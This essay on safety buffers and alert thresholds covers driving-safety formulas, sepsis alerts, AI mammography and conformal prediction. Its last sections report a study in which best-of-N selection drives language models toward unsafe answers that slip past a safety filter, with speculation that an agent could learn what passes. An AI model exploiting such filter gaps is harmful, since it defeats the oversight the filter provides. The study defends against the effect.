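The scheduling problem in *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning*, a study from July 2026, meets both conditions. The study simulates four sensors that share one wireless link to a controller. Time is divided into slots, and the age of a sensor's data is roughly the number of slots since the controller last received a fresh reading. Each sensor has a deadline that the age of its data must never exceed. In every slot, the controller divides the link's time among the transmitters. If a sensor's data have age *A* and the allocation refreshes a fraction *r* of them, the new age is 1 + (1 − *r*)*A*. If the age and the deadline are both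 10, *r* must be at least 0.1 to meet the deadline.

To test the margin, the researchers gave every sensor a deadline of 10 slots and disturbed each allocation by a random error of size ε, as rounding or imperfect hardware might. A margin ξ makes the scheduler aim for an age of 10 − ξ. The rule for bounded errors from the previous section becomes

ξ ≥ *L*ε,

where the sensitivity constant *L* is the most that one unit of allocation error can add to the age. The proof is short. Age changes linearly with the allocation, so an error of size ε adds at most *L*ε, and the margin absorbs it.

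The researchers tried 64 combinations of margin and noise, with five runs of 400 slots for each. Without a margin, noise of only 0.005 caused misses in 47% of slots. No combination that satisfied the rule had any misses. *L* averaged about 1.49, so for noise of 0.005 the rule requires a margin of 0.0075 slots, less than a thousandth of the deadline. Such a small margin can make this much difference because when a scheduler runs right at its deadline, any error in the wrong direction causes a miss, and roughly half of the errors go that way.

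The theorem requires the margin to cover the highest sensitivity in any slot, but 1.49 is an average over the run. A designer who knew only that the refresh fractions lie between 0 and 1 would have to assume that *L* could reach 20. The margin would then be 0.1 slots, 13 times as large but only 1% of the deadline.

Eliminating missed deadlines can degrade performance much more than this margin does. In a separate experiment, the study compared its own scheduler, which corrects every unsafe allocation before using it, with one that limits violations only over the long run. The strict scheduler missed no deadlines, while the other missed them in 1.65% of slots. However, the total age of the data was 2.53 times as high under the strict scheduler, averaging about 5 slots instead of 2. The researchers designed the simulated link to induce unsafe allocations, so the ratio could be quite different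 on an ordinary link.

### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Road traffic has few firm limits, so designers have to assume some. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of careful driving that they developed at the company Mobileye. One of its rules gives the minimum distance that a car must keep behind another:

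*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*ᵣ) − *v*բ²/(2*b*բ).

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*բ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than *a* and can always brake at *b*ᵣ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *b*բ. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as the rule allows for, just as the rear car is speeding up. The rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes only as hard as it can be relied on to. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to regulators, so the table uses illustrative ones. Both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), and *a* is 2, *b*ᵣ is 5 and *b*բ is 8, all in metres per second squared.

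| Term | What it measures | Response in 0.5 s | Response in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*ᵣρ | Distance covered at the original speed before braking | 10.0 m | 30.0 m |
| ½*a*ρ² | Extra distance from accelerating during that time | 0.3 m | 2.3 m |
| (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*ᵣ) | Rear car's braking distance from its new speed | 44.1 m | 52.9 m |
| −*v*բ²/(2*b*բ) | Front car's braking distance, which the rear car can also use | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
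| *d* | Minimum distance | 29.4 m | 60.2 m |

One more second of response time doubles the buffer, adding 31 metres. Twenty of those metres come from travelling at the original speed for another second, and most of the rest come from starting to brake at a higher speed. A predictor that recognises danger sooner can therefore allow a much shorter buffer.

The assumed limits matter as much. If the front car brakes harder than *b*բ, the proof no longer holds and the cars may collide. A designer could prevent this by making *b*բ very large, but the rule would then require as much distance behind a moving car as behind a stationary one. The shorter distance in the table would rise from 29 to 54 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this extreme because traffic could not flow normally.

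Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, checked the rule in a joint project with Intel, whose test cars were using it. They found that it can miss collisions during braking because it compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the front car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the rear car responds after one second without accelerating and brakes at 8. The rear car needs 45 metres to stop and the front car 50, so the formula allows a gap of zero. But the rear car gains 2 metres on the front car before braking and another 2 before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of at least 4 metres. The original proof assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes, and Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for cases where it does not.

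Koopman and colleagues also doubt that a single worst-case distance would work on all roads. If ice reduces the rear car's braking to 1 metre per second squared while the front car still has grip, the 29-metre distance in the example grows to 206 metres. Few people would want a car that kept that distance on a dry road. They propose dividing the range of operating conditions into small regions, each with its own proven distance. The car could still choose the wrong region, so the buffer depends on a predictor.

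### Cars that the sensors miss

The formula takes the distance to the car ahead as an input, so it cannot account for a car that the sensors have not detected. It can tolerate modest errors in the measured distance if the designer adds a margin to the minimum. For example, if the range estimate may be up to 10% too long, the rear car in the table would need a reading of at least 32.3 metres to ensure that the true gap is at least the required 29.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that ordinary comfortable driving already keeps a car far enough above the minimum distance to absorb reasonable measurement errors.

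*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a safety model of this kind also reduces the number of sensing failures that matter. For example, failing to detect an object 50 metres from the side of the road would not change what the car does. Under the model's assumptions, only sensing failures that prevent a proper response can lead to an accident. This helps developers decide what to test, but the remaining failures include the most dangerous ones.

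Some missed detections can be expressed as the distance a car travels before it detects an object. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) treats the share of objects that a detector finds as its chance of success in each camera frame, and calculates how many frames it needs on average. If a camera takes 10 frames a second and the car travels at 20 metres per second, the car moves 2 metres per frame. A detector that succeeds half the time needs two frames on average, or 4 metres. If the frames are independent, it needs more than seven about once in 128 times, and the car travels over 14 metres. A buffer based on the average would not allow for these longer delays.

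Missed detections in successive frames are often not independent. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a stopped car ahead. Once the tracking software has detected the car, it loses track of it only after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed 10% of frames at random, 14 misses in a row would happen about once in 100 trillion sequences. But if the detector does not recognise an overturned lorry, it may miss the lorry in every frame, and the 14-frame allowance then gives almost no protection.

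### Buffers calculated from data

A safe following distance can be calculated from physics, but many learned systems have no equation for how much error they can tolerate. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, estimate this by experiment. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The researchers interrupt an agent during a game, replace its next *n* actions with random ones, and measure the average loss of reward. The safety margin is the largest number of random actions that keeps this loss within a chosen tolerance. A cautious estimate of the margin is therefore a low one, and a low estimate is a signal for a human supervisor to pay attention.

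These experiments simulate many futures, which takes too long during a game. Grushin and colleagues therefore use a quick risk score, the difference between the agent's ratings of its best and worst available actions. They collected 1,000 samples that pair this score with the measured losses for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. For each score and number of actions, they take the 95th percentile of the losses. If the percentiles were 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.7 for 1, 2, 4 and 8 actions, and the tolerance were 1, the margin would be four actions.

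The method was tested on two agents that play Beamrider, a shooting game. With a tolerance of 1, one agent's margin averaged 9.2 actions over a game but only 2.5 just before the agent was destroyed. The other's fell from 4.7 to 2. For the first agent, 47% of losses came in the riskiest 5% of moments, so a person who watched only those moments might prevent almost half of the losses. For the second agent, only 22% did, so more than three-quarters would go unsupervised.

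With a poor risk score, a buffer based on the 95th percentile is overly conservative when critical moments with low scores are fairly common, and misses them when they are rare. Suppose 100 moments have the same low score, but six of them are critical. The 95th percentile then falls among the six, so all 100 moments get a tiny margin and the supervisor has to watch 94 harmless ones. If only four are critical, the percentile falls among the harmless moments, and all 100 get a comfortable margin, including the four critical ones.

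On new samples, the percentile limits held between 93% and 100% of the time, close to the intended 95%. But before calculating the limits, the researchers removed the 5% of samples with the highest risk scores, where they had too little data for a reliable estimate. Many of the losses occur at those scores. The definition can also miss danger, as Grushin and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent is already steering towards its own destruction, random actions may do no worse, so the measured loss is small despite the great danger. In Beamrider, the risk score tended to stay high at such moments, which partly compensated for this flaw.

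Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026), in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, learn a margin for controlling electricity networks. They train a classifier to separate actions that respect the network's limits from actions that break them, with the widest possible gap between the two groups. When the classifier predicts a violation, a second controller replaces the action. They argue for a learned boundary partly on the grounds that control barrier functions, an established method, often restrict learning too much. But their guarantees are probabilistic, and a wide gap between known examples gives little assurance about an action unlike any of them.

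### When caution creates a hazard

The warehouse vehicle can usually stop without harming anyone, but a car on a busy road may not be able to. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the driving model, notes that the responses the model requires may be "quite harsh" by standards other than safety, such as comfort and fuel use. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also warn that a car braking hard at high speed for a false alarm, which they call a "ghost", may be hit from behind.

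For example, a self-driving car and a human-driven car 20 metres behind it are both travelling at 20 metres per second. When the self-driving car brakes, the human responds after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the self-driving car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the human's car hits it at a relative speed of about 14 metres per second. If it brakes at 4, the gap shrinks by 13.5 metres and the cars don't collide. Gentle braking would be better if the obstacle the self-driving car detected isn't real, but a real one might require hard braking.

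The right choice depends on how often the alarm is false. Suppose 99 of every 100 emergency stops are false alarms and another car is following too closely 5% of the time. A hundred stops would then prevent one collision and cause about five. Those five may be less severe, since the cars are moving in the same direction, but a longer buffer that triggers more emergency stops could still do more harm than good. Under the driving model, the driver behind is responsible for such a crash, provided the front car braked no harder than *b*բ. A developer that counted only crashes its own car was responsible for would leave these out.

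Sometimes no direction is safe. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot ensure that none of them will hit it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that a car would have to stay in the car park to avoid every such situation. Their model therefore guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident, though it may still be in one.

The model also limits how much caution it requires by letting a following car assume that the car ahead has kept a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. Without this assumption, the following car would have to allow for the car ahead swerving at the last moment and revealing a stationary car. At 30 metres per second, with braking of 10 metres per second squared, it would need 45 metres to stop even if it responded instantly, which is more than drivers commonly leave on motorways. When the assumption fails, the following car may crash despite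 obeying every rule. In the earlier example, a car with a 29.4-metre gap to the stationary car would hit it at nearly 16 metres per second.

A system may also lack the room to keep a fixed buffer from two hazards at once. For example, a car 1.9 metres wide that has to pass through a 3.5-metre gap between a cyclist and oncoming traffic has only 1.6 metres to spare. It cannot keep a metre clear on both sides, and giving the cyclist more room brings it closer to the oncoming cars. Waiting behind the cyclist solves the problem only if the car still has time to slow down.

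*Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* gives a simple example of two safety limits that conflict. Two sensors both have data of age 2 and a deadline of 2, and the link can carry one packet per slot. Whichever sensor sends its packet, the other's age rises to 3. Splitting the slot evenly would keep both at 2, but the link cannot send half a packet. The paper points out that increasing the margin cannot create a safe choice here. It suggests reporting the problem and then choosing the action with the smallest worst violation. A designer who relies on buffers needs a rule like this for when the buffers conflict.

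### Errors of category

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list four kinds of sensing error: missing an object, detecting one that isn't there, mismeasuring a position or speed, and misreading what something means, such as the colour of a traffic light. A distance buffer is designed for measurement errors. If a car reads a closed lane as open, as robotaxis have done, it can keep a safe distance from every vehicle it sees and still drive into the roadworks, even with twice the buffer.

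A small measurement error can also put an object in the wrong category. In an example from the same paper, a car travels at 30 metres per second with a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. If that vehicle is in the car's own lane and there is no time to change lanes, the car must start braking at once at 3 metres per second squared or more. If the vehicle is at the roadside, the car need not brake hard. A 5-metre position error is only 3.3% of the distance, but it can make the car assign the vehicle to the wrong lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore recommend measuring sideways position relative to the lane, because an error of that size is large on that scale.

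A buffer can cover an uncertain category if the car prepares for every plausible one. When a car cannot tell which route another car will take, the driving model requires it to respond safely to all the possibilities. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* suggests planning for the reasonable worst case while the software's classification of an object keeps changing. Both methods need a predictor that can detect when its predictions are uncertain. If it predicts with high confidence that the closed lane is open, the car will not plan for the lane being closed.

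### How people use up a buffer

Even a buffer of the right size can shrink if people adapt to it. People who feel better protected may take more risks, which psychologists and economists call risk compensation. If the warehouse workers' habits used up half of the 1.38-metre buffer, the failure rate under the exponential tail would rise from one in a million approaches to one in 1,000.

The best-known argument for risk compensation is *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) by the economist Sam Peltzman. He concluded that safety devices required in American cars had not reduced road deaths overall, because drivers had responded by taking more risks. Some of his data suggested that the rules saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths. A later study of Munich taxis found that drivers of cabs with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully and had about as many accidents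 as drivers of cabs without them.

However, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied seat-belt laws across American states and found that the laws reduced deaths, with no significant sign that belted drivers endangered others more. Drivers may respond differently to better brakes because they notice the improvement every time they brake, while a seat belt changes little about how the car handles. If so, people are more likely to compensate for a buffer they can see working, such as a vehicle that always stops well short of them, than for a hidden one. None of these studies concerned AI systems, so they are a reason to monitor how people behave around a machine, but they don't show how much of the buffer people will use up.

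Organisations can use up a buffer too, by treating each near miss as proof that the buffer is large enough. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint sealed by rubber O-rings in one of its booster rockets. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it to a depth of one radius, so NASA officials spoke of a "safety factor of three".

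The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, rejected this use of the term in his appendix to its report. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, he argued, the design has failed and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam should not have cracked at all. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, and he wrote that "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong." NASA had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the measurements it was fitted to were twice what it predicted. Nobody understood the cause well enough to rule out deeper erosion on the next flight.

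The same reasoning applies to the warehouse vehicle's half-metre buffer. Suppose the vehicle has once stopped 33 centimetres too late. The 17 centimetres left over do not show that the buffer is large enough. If the scanner's errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, an error that large should occur only about once in 2,000 approaches. If it occurs in the first hundred, the more likely explanation is a cause that the designer left out, such as a reflective wall, and the next error from that cause could be several metres.

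## Conservative thresholds

A conservative threshold interrupts work only when the predictor reports a danger, whereas a buffer takes up time or space on every trip. Hospitals use such thresholds to decide when software should alert a nurse, and AI companies' safety policies name capabilities at which stricter safeguards begin. A low enough threshold can make even a mediocre predictor safe, but only if the owner can tolerate the warehouse vehicle stopping whenever there is doubt.

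### Chow's rule

Let *p* be the probability that driving on ends in a collision, *c* the cost of stopping and *L* the loss from a collision. Driving on has an expected cost of *pL*, and stopping costs *c* for certain. The vehicle should therefore drive on only if

*p* < *c*/*L*.

This is a form of Chow's rule, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on predictors that can decline to answer, traces to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. In the equivalent version in *Odds Law* (2026), a system should answer a question only if its probability of being correct exceeds 1 − *c*/*L*.

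If a stop costs 1 cent in lost time and a collision costs €10,000, the vehicle should stop when the risk of a collision exceeds one in a million. It should drive on at a risk of one in 2 million and stop at one in 500,000, so its predictor must be able to tell these two risks apart. A designer therefore cannot avoid building a very accurate predictor by choosing a cautious threshold.

Suppose the predictor estimates the risk at one in 2 million for a group of scenes with glass partitions, where the true risk is one in 10,000. The vehicle drives on at an expected cost of €1, a hundred times the cost of stopping. A cut-off of one in 10 million would make it stop in these scenes, but also in every harmless scene with the same estimate.

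The predictor does not need to get every probability exactly right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the cut-off a probability falls. It makes no difference whether the risk in an empty aisle is one in 10 million or one in a billion. But estimates near the cut-off have to be accurate, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that such probabilities are hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks.

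A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that about 1% of the cases it rates as 1% likely to be dangerous are dangerous. Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, tested the value of calibration on 75,000 search queries from a photo management system. A small language model handled the easy queries and passed the harder ones to a larger model that cost three times as much to run. Kotte used past errors to convert the small model's confidence into an error probability, which cut the average calibration error from 12 percentage points to 3. At the target accuracy, the pair cost 31% less than sending every query to the larger model. Kotte concludes that calibration deserves more engineering effort than the choice of threshold.

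An average error of 3 percentage points is good enough for sorting search queries, but it is 30,000 times a cut-off of one in a million. The average can also hide the cases that matter most. Kotte warns that a small share of queries may look ordinary to the model but still have a high chance of error, so the threshold hands over too few of them. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites earlier research which found that standard systems of this kind can be poorly calibrated on the predictions they accept.

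A predictor with poor calibration can still rank cases well. *Chinese Decision* (2026) tested three language models that choose between options and assign a probability to each. When the models skipped the 20% of hard decisions on which they were least confident, they got 92.5% to 94.7% of the rest right. When they skipped half, all three got more than 99.3% right. The largest model ranked its own errors best even though its probabilities were less well calibrated. Skipping half the decisions is a serious drawback for most uses, and an error rate of 0.7% is still 7,000 times one in a million.

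Chow's rule also assumes that stopping ends the danger. If the system hands over to a person who fails with probability *h*, the expected loss from handing over is *c* + *hL*, and the cut-off rises to *c*/*L* + *h*. If a remote operator fails once in 1,000 handovers, the vehicle should keep control until its estimated risk exceeds about one in 1,000. When a system hands over only its hardest cases, *h* should be measured on those cases. In Kotte's test, the larger model scored 0.928 on the queries it received and 0.932 on all queries, so its average only slightly overstated how well it handled the queries passed to it. Kotte expects a larger gap in fields where the same cases are hard for both models.

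### Misses and false alarms

Lowering the cut-off reduces misses and adds false alarms. When dangers are rare, false alarms can greatly outnumber true ones even if the predictor is good. Suppose one scene in 100,000 is dangerous, and the predictor raises an alarm in 99% of dangerous scenes and 1% of safe ones. In 10 million scenes there are

- 100 dangerous scenes, of which the predictor detects 99 and misses 1
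- 9,999,900 safe scenes, of which 99,999 cause a false alarm.

If 1 in 100,000 cases is dangerous and the false-alarm rate is 1%, there are about 1,000 false alarms for each true one, so about 0.1% of alarms are real. To bring the ratio down to one to one, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

Whether a thousand false alarms are too many depends on what each one costs. At 1 cent per stop, the 99,999 needless stops cost about €1,000, while the system prevents 99 collisions that would have cost €990,000. If each alarm instead takes €20 of a person's time, the false alarms cost about €2 million, roughly twice the savings. Unlike a brake, a person who has checked 500 false alarms in a row may not look closely at the next alarm, which would bring the whole system's detection rate below the predictor's 99%.

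The next table shows how fast false alarms grow as the designer lowers the threshold, assuming that the predictor gives each scene a danger score and that the scores of safe and dangerous scenes follow two normal curves of equal width. For predictor A, the centres of the curves are 4.65 standard deviations apart, which gives the detection and false-alarm rates in the example. For predictor B, they are 5.42 standard deviations apart.

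| Share of dangers detected | False-alarm rate, predictor A | False-alarm rate, predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 5.9% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 18% | 4.5% |
| 99.999% | 35% | 12% |

A predictor's trade-off curve is the set of miss and false-alarm rates it can achieve at different thresholds. Lowering A's threshold moves the system along A's curve. Raising detection from 99% to 99.999% this way cuts misses a thousandfold, but the vehicle then stops in a third of all safe scenes. Replacing A with B gives the designer a different curve, on which the system can have a tenth of the misses with no more false alarms.

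The table is optimistic because it assumes that every danger raises the score. If 1% of dangerous scenes look exactly like safe ones to the predictor, as a scene with a glass partition can, no threshold separates them. The vehicle could stop in half of those scenes only by also stopping in half of the safe ones.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have years of experience with thresholds that produce too many alarms. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At the threshold the study examined,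 the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

Only about 12% of the patients that Epic's sepsis model flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each. The model's area under the curve, the probability that it scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic dated the start of sepsis. Epic used the moment a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised.

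A threshold can also become unsuitable when the mix of patients changes. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, and that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff.

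Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version did better at every threshold and every site, so Epic had improved the tradeoff between missed cases and false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

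Staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one hospital to 37 at another, on a scale of 0 to 100, so the first hospital would have missed more cases than it expected if it had copied the second's cut-off. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old one.

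Many hospitals try to reduce the burden by muting alerts for some hours after each one. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested this in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), using data from 31,951 hospital stays near Boston and the new version without local tuning. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. There were 6 false alerts for every true one counting each patient once, and 24 counting each prediction separately. When the researchers muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing. They think early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silenced the alerts that would have come closer to its onset.

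Sepsis is fairly common. If it affected only one hospital stay in 100,000 and the model still flagged the same shares of sick and healthy patients, it would produce about 20,000 false alerts for each true one, instead of 6.

### Breast screening with AI

In a Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support improved detection without adding false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other, an AI system scored the X-rays, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

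Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a September 2026 review, reports that radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI. Telling the radiologists to recall more women instead of using AI would probably have found more cancers but also caused more false alarms.

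The reduction in missed cancers is less certain than the detection rates suggest. A cancer counts as missed if doctors diagnose it between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Screening itself found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The totals are about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without, although random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal.

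Most of the extra cancers detected therefore had no counterpart among the standard group's known misses. Some would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm. The increase appeared in invasive cancers but not in early "in situ" ones, which makes it somewhat less likely that the extra cancers were harmless.

A predictor can also improve without catching more of the cases that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of the software used in the Swedish trial with a newer one, on past X-rays. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For cancers that radiologists had missed and that emerged between screenings, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the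 older version.

### Conformal prediction

Thresholds set by trial and error come with no guarantee about misses. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that provides one, without any assumption about the shape of the tail. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to warning systems for drivers and robots. In the warehouse, the method would work as follows:

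1. Collect past dangerous situations, say 99 in which the vehicle would have come too close to an obstacle if nobody had intervened.
2. For each one, look up the clearance that the predictor forecast beforehand. These forecasts are often too long, which is why a threshold needs to allow for error.
3. Sort the 99 forecasts and take the fifth largest, say 1.8 metres.
4. From then on, warn whenever the forecast clearance is 1.8 metres or less.

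The method misses a new dangerous situation only if the forecast for that situation is above 1.8 metres, which would put it among the five largest of the 100 old and new forecasts. If the new situation is of the same kind as the old ones, its forecast is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance of a miss is 5%. The argument requires only that the old and new cases are "exchangeable", meaning that every order in which they might have occurred is equally likely.

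The proof does not depend on the quality of the predictor, but a poor predictor can cause many more false alarms. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with software that predicts whether a robot will fail to pick up an object. With a target of 5% misses, the system missed 5% of failures and gave false alarms on 11% of successful picks. When they replaced the predictions with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the system gave false alarms on 90–95% of picks that would have succeeded.

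With a good predictor, the method needs little data. On recorded city driving with 50 to 70 dangerous examples, the false alarm rate was generally well below 1%. The method can guarantee an average miss rate of at most 5% with as few as 19 dangerous examples. A standard statistical guarantee, which limits the long-run miss rate of one particular threshold with 95% confidence, needs at least 59 dangerous examples for the same 5% limit, and more if the system misses any of them.

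The number of dangerous examples still restricts how low the miss rate can go. With *T* examples, the most cautious useful threshold is the largest forecast among them, which misses a new danger with probability 1/(*T* + 1). To go lower, the system has to add alarms at random. Luo and colleagues prove that for a miss rate of ε, any method that relies only on the order of the forecasts gives false alarms at a rate of at least

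1 − (1 + *T*)ε.

With 49 examples and a target of 1%, the figure is 50%. With a target of one in a million, it is 99.995%, no matter how good the predictor is. Few systems need a rate that low, because the rate applies only to dangerous cases. If one scene in 100,000 is dangerous, a system that misses 5% of dangerous scenes misses one in every 2 million scenes overall.

The guarantee is an average, which can hide several problems. One is that a warehouse may happen to collect unrepresentative examples. If many warehouses each collected 99 examples, their miss rates would average 5%, but about one warehouse in ten would have a rate above 8%.

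An average miss rate can also conceal a much higher rate in rare conditions. Suppose 90% of dangerous situations occur on dry floors, where the system misses 1%, and 10% on wet floors, where it misses 41%. The overall miss rate is the guaranteed 5%, but the system is unsafe on wet floors. A designer can calibrate a separate threshold for wet floors, but must know in advance that wetness matters and have enough examples of dangerous situations on wet floors. Luo and colleagues leave guarantees for particular conditions, such as rain, to future work.

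Misses may also cluster. The guarantee covers each dangerous situation separately, so it can hold even if one miss makes the next more likely. Luo and colleagues think this matters little to a driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but could matter to a company with a large fleet. In their driving tests, the miss rate varied little between samples, so the misses didn't seem to cluster.

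Finally, the guarantee holds only while new dangers resemble the recorded ones. A change in how often dangers occur doesn't affect it, because the calculation uses only the dangerous examples. But if none of the 99 recorded situations involved glass, the 5% figure does not apply to the first glass partition. Recalibrating would take a few dozen new examples, which Luo and colleagues say are fairly easy to collect. That may be true of failed robot grasps, but it would be unacceptable to recalibrate by waiting for a few dozen fatal accidents.

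### How optimisation finds the misses

A system's own choices can break the guarantee. Suppose the warehouse software considers 1,000 routes, discards those that look dangerous and takes the fastest of the rest. A route through a glass partition looks clear and short. The threshold may wrongly pass only one route in 1,000, but if the wrongly passed routes tend to look fast, the software will choose them far more often than that.

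*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies this effect in language models. In best-of-*N* selection, a model writes *N* answers to the same request, a safety filter removes those it scores as unsafe, and a reward model, which estimates quality, picks the best of the rest. The paper shows that increasing *N*, which should improve the chosen answer, can also make it more dangerous.

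In the simplest example, 39% of candidate answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass by mistake, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The safe answers have a true quality of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model adds a normally distributed error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones. In the simulation, the selected answer was unsafe 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192.

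As the search grew, the average true quality of the chosen answers fell from 0.79 to 0.20, even though their estimated quality kept rising. The tails of the error distribution explain this drop. Among 8,192 candidates, about 3,200 safe answers and about 82 unsafe ones pass the filter. The best of these safe answers is likely to have an error of about 3.5 standard deviations, for a score of 0.8 + 3.5 × 0.2 = 1.5. An unsafe answer beats that score if its error exceeds 1.3 standard deviations, which happens about 10% of the time, so the chance that all 82 fall short is about 2 in 10,000.

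Making the filter more accurate only delays the effect. Wachi and colleagues prove that if the reward scores of the unsafe answers that pass have a sufficiently heavier upper tail, the chance of choosing one approaches certainty as *N* grows, however rare they are. In the worst case, where every such answer outscores every safe one, a filter that wrongly passes one answer in a million gives a 95% chance of an unsafe choice after about 3 million candidates. The effect comes from searching for a high score, since choosing at random among the answers that pass does not produce it.

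The effect was much smaller with real language models, and in one case it reversed. The researchers had a model write 256 answers to each of 714 requests from collections of harmful prompts, and used a separate classifier to judge which were unsafe. The unsafe share of selected answers was 9.1% with one candidate. With 256 candidates, it rose to 13.4% under one reward model and fell to 6.8% under another. The candidates and the filter were the same in both tests, so the difference came entirely from how the reward models ranked the answers. A developer who measures only the filter's miss rate cannot tell which outcome to expect.

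As a remedy, Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, which limits how strongly the system can favour any one answer. The method first cuts off extreme reward scores, then draws an answer at random from those that passed the filter, giving more weight to higher scores. A setting β controls how much more weight they get. If *R* is the range of scores after the cut, no answer's weight can exceed 1 + *R*/β times the average. With scores between 0 and 4 and β equal to 1, the limit is 5 times the average. If 2.5% of the answers that pass are unsafe, the chance of choosing one is therefore at most 12.5%, however many candidates the model writes.

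In exchange, the system gives up some of the benefit of searching for good answers. The method cannot detect which answers the filter passed by mistake, and it is not always safer than the ordinary method of taking the highest-scoring answer. With the second reward model, it chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the ordinary method. Wachi and colleagues therefore also recommend better filters, and reward models that do not overrate unsafe answers.

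Their proofs cover only candidates that the model writes independently. An AI agent that revises its plan after each rejection can learn what passes the filter. They suspect this would find the filter's misses faster, but they have not tested it.

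## Redundancy

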